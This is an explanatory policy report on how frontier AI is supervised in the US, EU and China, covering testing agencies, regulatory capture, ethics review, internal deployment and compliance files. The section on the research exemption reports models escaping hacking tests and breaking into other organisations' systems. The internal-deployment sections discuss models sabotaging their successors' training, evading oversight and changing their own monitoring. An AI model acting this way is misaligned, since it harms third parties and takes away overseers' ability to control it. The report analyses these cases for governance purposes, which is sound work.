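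Funding alone is not enough to recruit staff. The U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme to recruit technologists, began in December 2025 and had brought in ten people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of NIST has been filling in since. This turnover might reasonably make an engineer with an offer from a frontier developer doubt that the centre will exist in two years.

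Some tests also need secure buildings and computers. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, the examiner must know the right answer, which is secret. For this reason, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment in 2024. CAISI leads only unclassified tests. An executive order of June 2026 creates a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The EU has no weapons laboratories of its own, so the AI Office must rely on member states or contractors for comparable knowledge.

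Secure computers also protect the developer, because a supervisor that stores a copy of an unreleased model gives spies a second place to steal it from. Testing on the developer's own servers avoids this, but may let the developer see which questions the testers ask. For the most sensitive tests, a government facility with no outside connection is probably worth its cost.

### Distance from politicians

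In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics fear that officials could alter or bury test results to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

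The critics' worry is harder to dismiss because CAISI no longer publishes its work as before. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). ABC News reported that publication had stopped by November, though the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. If officials publish the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones, readers will struggle to trust the results for either, even if the testing is honest.

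The AI Office faces political pressure too, because the Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. The Commission went ahead with the fine, but a future commissioner may hesitate to withdraw an American model from the market during tariff talks.

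Complete independence would not be ideal either, because voters need a way to remove people who misjudge how much risk the public should accept. A sensible division is for politicians to set the aims and budget while officials with fixed terms decide individual cases and publish their reasons. The FTC has roughly this structure, and one party can hold at most three of its five seats. But Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members in March 2025.

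### Regulatory capture

Supervisors can also come to serve an industry's interests at the public's expense, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal outcome. A few companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from each decision, so they follow every draft and hire people to influence it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same.

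An industry rarely needs bribes to capture its regulators, because officials depend on it for information, hope to work there, and spend much of their time talking to its engineers. The US Minerals Management Service supervised offshore drilling and also collected the government's royalties from it. Investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010, the government split the agency to separate safety regulation from revenue collection. CAISI's double role as the AI industry's tester and contact resembles the arrangement that the split was meant to end.

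AI is especially prone to this because few people understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the developers. Miles Brundage, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Excluding everyone with ties like these would remove much of the available expertise. The EU instead publishes the panel members' declarations of interest. Its Advisory Forum has one co-chair for commercial interests and another for non-commercial ones. Disclosure helps outsiders notice conflicts, but it doesn't stop experts from sharing a former employer's assumptions.

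Bennett proposes that officials follow one company continuously. This would deepen their knowledge of the company, but it would also give them years to befriend the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by normally moving its resident inspectors to another plant within seven years. An AI supervisor might need to move people sooner because the companies change so quickly, and it would lose some knowledge with each move.

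Some critics expect capture to produce rules that are too strict, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a smaller rival. High thresholds reduce that danger by exempting smaller companies. Supporters of supervision also ask what would replace it. ARI notes that all three leading developers have broken or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to prevent it. A captured supervisor may do little better, but a later government can still use its powers properly.

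### Existing regulators or a new agency?

Kupor told Curi that the Super Intelligence Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Britain has done this since 2023, leaving AI in medicine to the medicines regulator and AI in banking to the financial regulator. Such agencies already have legal powers and know their fields. For example, an employment regulator understands what makes a hiring test unfair, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

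But each regulator then needs its own AI experts. If ten agencies each hired ten experts at IFP's estimated cost, they would together spend $35 million a year, more than twice CAISI's current funding. In 2024 the British government set aside £10 million to build AI skills across all its regulators. Separate agencies may also miss a fault in a general-purpose model used in many products, because each sees only some of the complaints. And if a developer loses control of a model before releasing it, no sector regulator is clearly responsible.

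A single agency could bring scarce experts together, but it takes time to build and gives lobbyists one target instead of ten. The EU's AI Office, for example, opened in 2024 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The EU has sensibly combined central and national supervision, with the AI Office responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities for most uses. Supervising a hiring assistant requires people who understand employment as well as people who can test the underlying model.

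### Three proposals for the United States

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body funded by the industry and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Firms that deal with the public must join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

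An AI body of this kind could pay staff more than the government does and would not depend on Congress for its budget each year. But frontier AI has far fewer companies than brokerage. If six developers shared IFP's $84 million equally, each would contribute $14 million, a trivial amount to them but a sixth of the supervisor's income. A company could then threaten the budget by leaving, unless the law required membership, as it does for brokers. Industry bodies can also miss serious wrongdoing. FINRA's predecessor failed to detect the largest known Ponzi scheme, run by Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on its board. The SEC missed it too, despite several detailed warnings, so government control does not guarantee detection either.

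Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed an AI Safety Board. Lobbyists generally find it harder to win over several members than one official, particularly if members' terms end in different years and dissenters can publish their reasons. But the dismissals at the FTC suggest that a board's independence depends on whether the president can remove its members at will.

A third proposal would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. An under secretary could get a meeting with the commerce secretary and argue for a budget. CAISI is badly placed to do either because it has no permanent director. But this design is also the most exposed to politics, since under secretaries are political appointees whom the president can dismiss. The under secretary would also work in a department whose purpose is to promote American business.

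ARI's conditions for any federal law offer a way to judge these designs. Developers may advise on standards, but a public authority must make the final decision and be able to punish breaches. ARI also wants the government to do the checking at first, because there is no mature market of private checkers, and later to delegate only to checkers it has approved. An industry-funded body could meet these conditions if a government agency approved its rules and could overrule it, as the SEC does with FINRA. The under secretary or the safety board could fill this role if they had enough technical staff to recognize when the industry body was wrong.

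## Can AI research be supervised before anything is released?

China already supervises some AI research before release. In early April 2026, ten official bodies issued trial measures, effective immediately, that require an ethics committee to review certain AI projects before work begins. The measures apply to research and development in China that may threaten human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development, a scope broad enough to cover universities, hospitals and companies of any size. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial translation, compares the system to the regulation of medical research because reviewers can stop a project they have already approved.

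### Following one application

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to develop software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a doctor's input each time. The project leader applies to the company's own AI ethics committee. The application includes a plan that names the staff and funders, describes the algorithms, and explains where the data will come from, how the team will test the software and who will use it. It must also include a risk assessment with plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed commitment to research ethics.

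Most of the rules on committee membership come from general measures that China adopted in 2023, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). A committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. For AI projects, it must include experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members must attend the meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree, so if five attend, four must agree. Outside specialists can advise but not vote. A company without a suitable committee must use an external review centre.

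The committee judges the project on six criteria.

| Criterion | What the committee examines | A question it might ask about the insulin software |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks | Will patients be healthier than with doses set by a doctor? |
| Fairness | The choice of training data and the precautions against bias | Do the data include children and pregnant women? |
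| Control and reliability | Performance in unusual conditions, users' ability to intervene, emergency plans | What happens if the glucose sensor fails? |
| Transparency | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks | Can patients find out why their dose changed? |
| Accountability | Logs that make every stage traceable, and staff qualifications | Could an investigator reconstruct an overdose? |
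| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Who can read the patients' records? |

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, ask for changes or reject it with reasons, though it can take longer over complex cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. The same committee considers the appeal and, if it finds the grounds sufficient, must decide again within seven working days.

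The insulin software would then need a second review, because it falls into one of three categories that the government considers especially risky. These are highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at stake, models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. The provincial authority convenes a panel with at least five specialists in the field, as well as experts in ethics and law, but no members of the company's own committee. The panel has 30 days to decide whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

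After approval, the committee must normally check on the insulin project at least every six months. It checks projects that are not on the list at least every twelve months. The committee can suspend or end a project at any point. If the risks change significantly, the project must go through both reviews again. For work no riskier than everyday life, two committee members can handle the whole review.

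The hiring assistant does not obviously fit any of the three listed categories, so in China it would probably need only the committee's approval. Getting that approval would still require someone to look at ten years of biased hiring decisions before engineers trained a model on them.

### How strict are the reviews?

Supervision depends heavily on a committee that the applicant's own employer sets up and pays for. The employer must let it work independently, but its members may be reluctant to delay a colleague's project or lose the company a contract. The expert panel is a better safeguard, but Article 26 of the measures lets listed projects skip it if they already need registration or approval under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI, and those rules include ethical requirements. Many chatbots capable of swaying opinion probably qualify, which would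 leave the internet regulator as the main outside check on them.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, points out in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* that the measures have no penalties of their own. Authorities must punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and scientific research. That may be difficult if a company skipped its ethics review but broke no other rule.

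China's industry ministry began piloting the AI ethics review system on 1 June 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each participating province was to nominate one or two cities, hold at least three expert reviews and report risks to the ministry, which would check progress every month. The cities were also to help write more than five technical standards and build a database of ethical problems. In August the ministry confirmed that several cities were taking part, but *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (Jiang, 2026) gave no figures. The pilot ended on 30 November, and its results do not seem to be public yet.

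Even good results might not show that the reviews are strict. The pilot's targets are based on the number of reviews and standards, so a province could meet them without rejecting anything. Cities also have a reason to report success, because those that perform well receive publicity and funding. Committees must send the government annual reports, but the measures do not require them to publish their decisions. Outsiders therefore don't know how many projects committees have turned down, how often expert panels have overruled them, or whether a review has ever stopped a frontier model.

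There is some reason to doubt the quality of ethics reviews. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (*AI与伦理*, 2026) that the competence of ethics committees at Chinese institutions varies widely, and that researchers must follow an approved plan in practice and not only on paper. Liu was talking about medicine, where such committees have far more experience than they do in AI. Vague criteria make the problem worse, since two competent committees could easily disagree about whether a project's risks are "reasonably balanced" against its benefits. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in China's industrial sector, wants developers to turn ethical principles into measurable indicators. That would help with bias or reliability, but it can't settle whether a project is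 worth doing.

### Europe's exemption for research

The EU took nearly the opposite approach. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid regulating products that might never exist. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. Because other EU laws still apply, a clinical trial of the insulin software would need an ethics committee's approval in Europe too. The exemption therefore matters most for work that involves no patients and little personal data, such as testing how well a frontier model can hack.

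In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from this kind of test and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal questions.

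Some lawyers think the AI Office has no power to investigate. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish firm William Fry, argued that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to call an escaped agent "put into service". A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both arguments from Euronews, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

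Scannell has the better argument about the Act's wording. The exemption depends on whether a developer has released the model or put it into service, and Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for its first use, for its intended purpose. Nobody at OpenAI intended its model to hack another company. The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either, because it concerns planned tests. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU, but the victim of a hack hardly "uses" the attacker's output. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act covers them.

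The Commission may have a more promising argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The EU's code of practice extends Article 55's duty to assess systemic risks to a model's entire life, including before release. But the code only covers models that already fall under the Act, so the argument would be fairly strong if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, and much weaker if it was entirely new. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

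### Models that never leave the company

Tests are supposed to be temporary and isolated, but employees may use an unreleased model every day, and the model may have access to the company's code and computers. This is usually called "internal deployment". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

An internal model can be more dangerous than the public version. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. These models may also be able to change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the developer's servers, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

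Internal use matters most when models help to build their successors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI wrote about 90% of the code inside the company, and OpenAI set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If a model makes a subtle mistake in its successor's training, or deliberately sabotages it, the fault could reach the public when the successor is released. Faster research also leaves outsiders less time to react. If supervisors first see a model at its release, other models may already have made many of the decisions that shaped it.

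Whether the AI Act covers internal models is disputed. Pistillo makes a good case that it often does. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use", so giving employees access could count. The research exemption in Article 2(8) would end at that point. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers only systems that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at making a product. By that analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that scientists train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a model that speeds up work on next year's commercial product.

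Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also think that the exemption for testing and development leaves room for this broad reading. But for general-purpose models, Article 2(1)(a) covers developers who place them on the market and doesn't mention putting them into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, partly fills the gap by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for its coding agent. That claim would be hard to believe if the agent writes most of the code for the company's products, but the Commission would have to prove that the exemption doesn't apply.

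American legislators have addressed internal use more explicitly, though they rely heavily on what companies choose to report.

| Law or bill | Main duty concerning internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess risks throughout the life of a covered model | The developer writes a detailed report only when it places the model on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Explain how the company manages internal risks; send the state a confidential summary every quarter | No definition of "extensive" internal use; no independent check of the summaries |
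| New York's RAISE Act | The same duties, plus registration of the developer every two years | The register lists developers, not their internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Give the government code, data and trained parameters on request | The ban on unapproved deployment applies only outside the company |

California and New York require large developers to consider the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. But a model can move from an experiment to everyday use without anyone clearly deciding to deploy it. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and then receives further training and new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change seemed important enough to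 report.

A more practical trigger might be the permissions a company gives its model. A supervisor could require a new assessment before a company lets its model start training runs, change its own monitoring or give instructions to other agents. An inspector could check these permissions in the company's access settings without having to decide what "extensive" means.

Supervisors would still have to know which models to ask about. A public chatbot attracts complaints, news stories and outside tests, while an internal model may attract no attention until something goes wrong. The federal bill would let the government demand a model's code and trained parameters, but officials can't request a model they don't know exists. Registering developers helps a little, and registering their most capable internal models would help more, although the government would then hold a list that foreign spies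 would want.

### From notification to approval

Governments could learn about a model earlier, before the developer trains it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a gradual system for the largest training runs:

1. The developer notifies the government that it plans a large training run.
2. As models become more dangerous, it must also submit a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a safety case. This would describe the capabilities it expects, its security and its plans for testing during training. Independent experts could comment on it.
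3. Eventually the developer may need the regulator's approval before it starts, as companies already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

A modest first step is to require developers to notify the government about large models. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required American companies to report plans for very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk. This may happen before training finishes. Notification is a small burden on companies and gives officials time to prepare tests or ask about security, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a model's development or release.

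A risk assessment provides much more information, if someone competent reads it. The AI Office has a small safety staff and could probably review only a few assessments a year in depth. Requiring approval would make the staffing problem worse, because every late answer would leave expensive computers idle. Belfield expects the burden to be small, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs and each does only one or two a year.

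Belfield suggests inspecting the largest data centres to catch companies that don't notify. Auditors might send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation that each chip must complete quickly. A chip busy with an undeclared training run could fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating. Governments could also allow only companies that accept supervision to buy advanced chips.

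The proposal assumes that progress depends mainly on larger training runs, and Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much less convincing if better algorithms became important. Better algorithms have since become important, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold Belfield had in mind, so the company would not have had to notify anyone about them. A better rule would also require notice when a company expects a training run to produce a model that matches or exceeds its best existing one. Developers already make such forecasts before paying for a run.

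### Limits on AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help to build better systems, which then build even better ones. Some people fear that progress could become too fast for humans to understand or control the result. The EU's code of practice already lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and several developers test for it. Pistillo notes that Anthropic's threshold is a model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company.

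Some scientists and politicians want binding limits. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Two months later, according to the magazine *Reason*, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

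A ban on using AI for AI research would need a workable definition. If it covered any AI assistance, it would outlaw the coding tools that almost every developer uses, including those that fix security faults. If it covered only fully autonomous research, a company could stay legal by having one employee click "approve" from time to time, and that employee might soon stop reading what the system proposed.

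The Beijing proposal is more workable because it focuses on human approval, provided that approval is serious. A law could require a named employee with the relevant expertise to read an explanation of what changed and why before approving each large training run designed by an AI system. Inspectors could then interview these employees and check the logs. The rule would slow research, which is part of its purpose, and rivals abroad might not follow it. But tightening it later would be easier than enforcing an outright ban now.

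### Would it stifle or censor research?

A system as broad as China's raises serious concerns about academic freedom. A student whose project carries an unusual risk may have to wait a month for permission, and a cautious committee may prefer familiar topics to controversial ones. Research that criticises powerful companies or the government could suffer most. Medicine has had ethics committees for decades, but they exist mainly to protect patients and volunteers, and many AI experiments involve neither. Belfield's proposal avoids most of this problem because no university can afford a frontier training run. Supervision of research is much easier to defend when it applies only to a few very large projects.

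American free-speech law would also limit what a government could do. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him, largely because researchers use such code to exchange ideas, though the decision does not bind future courts. Mark and Scher discuss the case in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's trained parameters, which are instructions to a machine.

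Even some supporters of restrictions on dangerous AI expect a ban on publishing research to face great difficulty. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A requirement to notify the government of a training run is different, because the company can still publish whatever it likes. Mandatory risk assessments should also be easier to defend than censorship of papers. Congress would have a stronger legal position if it regulated what companies do with their computers rather than what scientists write.

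Another objection is that nobody can predict the results of research. Developers are often surprised by what a model can do after training, so a committee that reads only the plan may approve a dangerous project or block a harmless one. This is a good argument against a single decision at the start, but a weaker one against reviews at several stages, with the power to pause if a model turns out to be more capable than expected. Some important precautions don't require any prediction. Before a hacking test, for example, a reviewer can ask how the developer knows that the model cannot reach the internet, and have an engineer try to get out of the test environment.

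Companies also worry that supervisors will leak their secrets. China's rules require committee members to keep what they learn confidential and to withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. In other countries, officials could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. Secrecy can also protect the public. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had wrongly concluded from their own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, and they spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

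Secrecy can hide dangerous research from people who would object to it. California's law partly addresses this by protecting employees responsible for safety who report serious risks, and by requiring large developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. New York's law has no such protection. The EU's scientific advisers have warned that many incidents at leading developers may go unreported, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an incident.

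## What must developers do while they build an AI model or product?

European law regulates a high-risk AI system much like a lift or a medical device, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. The developer must design the product to meet a list of requirements, keep a file of evidence that it does, and sign a declaration before the first sale. Nobody can write such a precise list for a frontier model, because nobody knows everything people will do with it. Its developer must instead look for the dangers it creates and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

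### The file for a hiring assistant

Suppose the company making the hiring assistant has 200 employees and builds it on a model rented from a larger developer. It starts risk management by listing the harms it can foresee, including those from predictable misuse, such as recruiters accepting every ranking without reading it. Under the AI Act, the company should first remove or reduce a risk through design, then add safeguards against what remains, and also give users information and training. For example, if it can hide applicants' names and photographs from the model, telling recruiters in the manual to watch for bias is not enough.

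The file might look like this:

| Requirement | What the company might include | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Each foreseeable harm, its likelihood, and the safeguard against it | See whether the safeguards exist in the product on sale |
| Data quality | Where the CVs came from, which groups are missing, results of bias tests | Recalculate the results |
| Technical documentation | Purpose, design choices, dated and signed test reports | Check that the company chose its measures before it saw the results |
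| Logging | The time, model version and score for each ranking | Reconstruct why one applicant ranked 400th |
| Human oversight | A screen that explains the ranking and lets recruiters overrule it | Count how often recruiters do so |
| Accuracy and security | Error rates, attempts to trick the model | Submit a CV with hidden instructions |
| Quality management | Who approves releases, handles complaints and orders corrections | Ask staff whether they follow the procedure |

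Data quality is probably the hardest part. The Act requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative", but gives no sample size. Suppose about a quarter of applicants in each group get an interview, and the company wants to measure the gap between two groups to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about 1,600 applications from each group (2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × (1.96 ÷ 0.03)²). It may easily have that many from women, but only thirty from blind people. If the company is honest, it will state in its file that the test could have missed a large bias against blind applicants.

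The company also has to know which applicants are disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of health data. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allow this use if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The company must disguise people's identities, keep the data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect applicants, but they make it harder for a hired auditor, or an inspector two years later, to repeat the test.

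The company that supplies the rented model has some of the evidence, and the Act requires a written agreement about the information and technical access it will provide. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV-ranker is in a weaker position. The chatbot's developer must normally help, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignored its terms, but it leaves the employer with all the duties of a developer and little of the information needed to fulfil them. Employers therefore have a good reason to buy a product designed for hiring instead.

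### When may a developer certify itself?

Once the hiring company has checked its own file, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the product in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, describes the CE mark as an indicator of conformity, not a test. The company remains responsible for the assessment even if it outsources the design.

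Some products need a notified body, an outside examiner that a government has approved. Whether a product needs one often depends on harmonised standards, technical standards that the European Commission has accepted as a way to meet the law. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the 2026 amendments.

| Product | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The developer |
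| High-risk biometric systems | The developer or a notified body, if the developer has fully applied the harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The same systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public supervisor acts as the notified body |
| Software that sets insulin doses | A notified body, under the law on medical devices |
| A toy with a high-risk AI safety part | The maker, if it has applied standards covering all the toy and AI requirements; otherwise a notified body |

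A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the hiring assistant keeps learning after release, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The company could let the model adjust its scores within stated limits, but would probably need a new assessment before selling it as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss.

The Commission can extend outside checks to hiring software and the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies, the organizations that carry out the checks. A shortage of them could keep safe products off the market for months. The Commission will struggle to judge how well self-assessment prevents harm unless authorities inspect a good sample of self-certified products.

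### Technical standards

A standard can turn "sufficiently representative" into instructions that two inspectors would apply in the same way. It might specify which groups to compare, how to calculate the sample size and how to report the margin of error, though not how large a gap between men and women is fair.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. Developers may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance in another way.

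Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The organisations adopted the first, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it has legal effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity were still in development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

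EN 18286, the first standard, helps a company organise its work and keep consistent records, so an inspector can check whether the company has a procedure for testing bias. The standards that would specify what a good bias test involves are among the missing ones, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the first standard "changes everything".

To speed up delayed standards, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if national members had already approved the draft. They also let a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they called the measure exceptional and temporary, and promised to address members' comments in the next version of a standard, so the first version could contain a known fault. The law firm CMS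 reported that several members of the technical committee feared the faster process would undermine consensus.

There is also a dispute over who gets to influence the drafts. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, raised concerns about the transparency of the two organisations and the range of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026 the Ombudsman backed more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A month earlier, the Commission had proposed making standard-setting faster and giving smaller companies a bigger role, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported. Openness is worth some delay here, because a committee that defines an adequate bias test makes a decision about fairness that few applicants will hear about.

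### The EU code for frontier models

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points developers to the code of practice instead. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk. For a model that turns out to be very good at hacking, the process would go roughly as follows:

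1. **Identify risks.** The developer must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks and writes scenarios, such as a gang using the model to shut down a hospital.
2. **Set acceptance levels.** It divides each risk into measurable tiers. One tier might be breaking into a poorly defended network, and the next breaking into a well-defended one. It decides which results would be unacceptable and leaves a safety margin in case its tests underestimate the model.
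3. **Evaluate.** It runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training compute, and a full assessment before release. The testers must try hard to draw out the model's abilities, since a half-hearted test could make a dangerous model look safe.
4. **Mitigate.** It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers or offer it only to vetted security firms. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead with the release.
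5. **Secure the weights.** The weights are the model's trained parameters, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. The developer must protect them from outside hackers and its own staff. It is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model.
6. **Report.** It gives the AI Office a framework describing this process and a report on each model, including its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public may see only a summary.

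The code also requires the developer to decide who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the hacking example, a product manager might own the risk, security engineers might help reduce it, internal auditors might check their work, and a board committee might oversee them all. The developer must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power, for example, a risk team cannot test the model properly.

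The code leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, largely to the developer. Two companies could test models that are equally capable of hacking and reach opposite conclusions about release while both following the code's procedure. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but has no common limit to hold them to.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the EU's AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that refuse, and the Commission expects them to show compliance by other means. According to the European Parliament's briefing,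 signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act, because only a harmonised standard does.

### Safety frameworks in the United States

California, New York and Illinois now require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework much like the one in the EU code. CSIS finds that these laws, the EU code and several American bills share four elements: a framework, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risk. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but legislators have dropped that idea.

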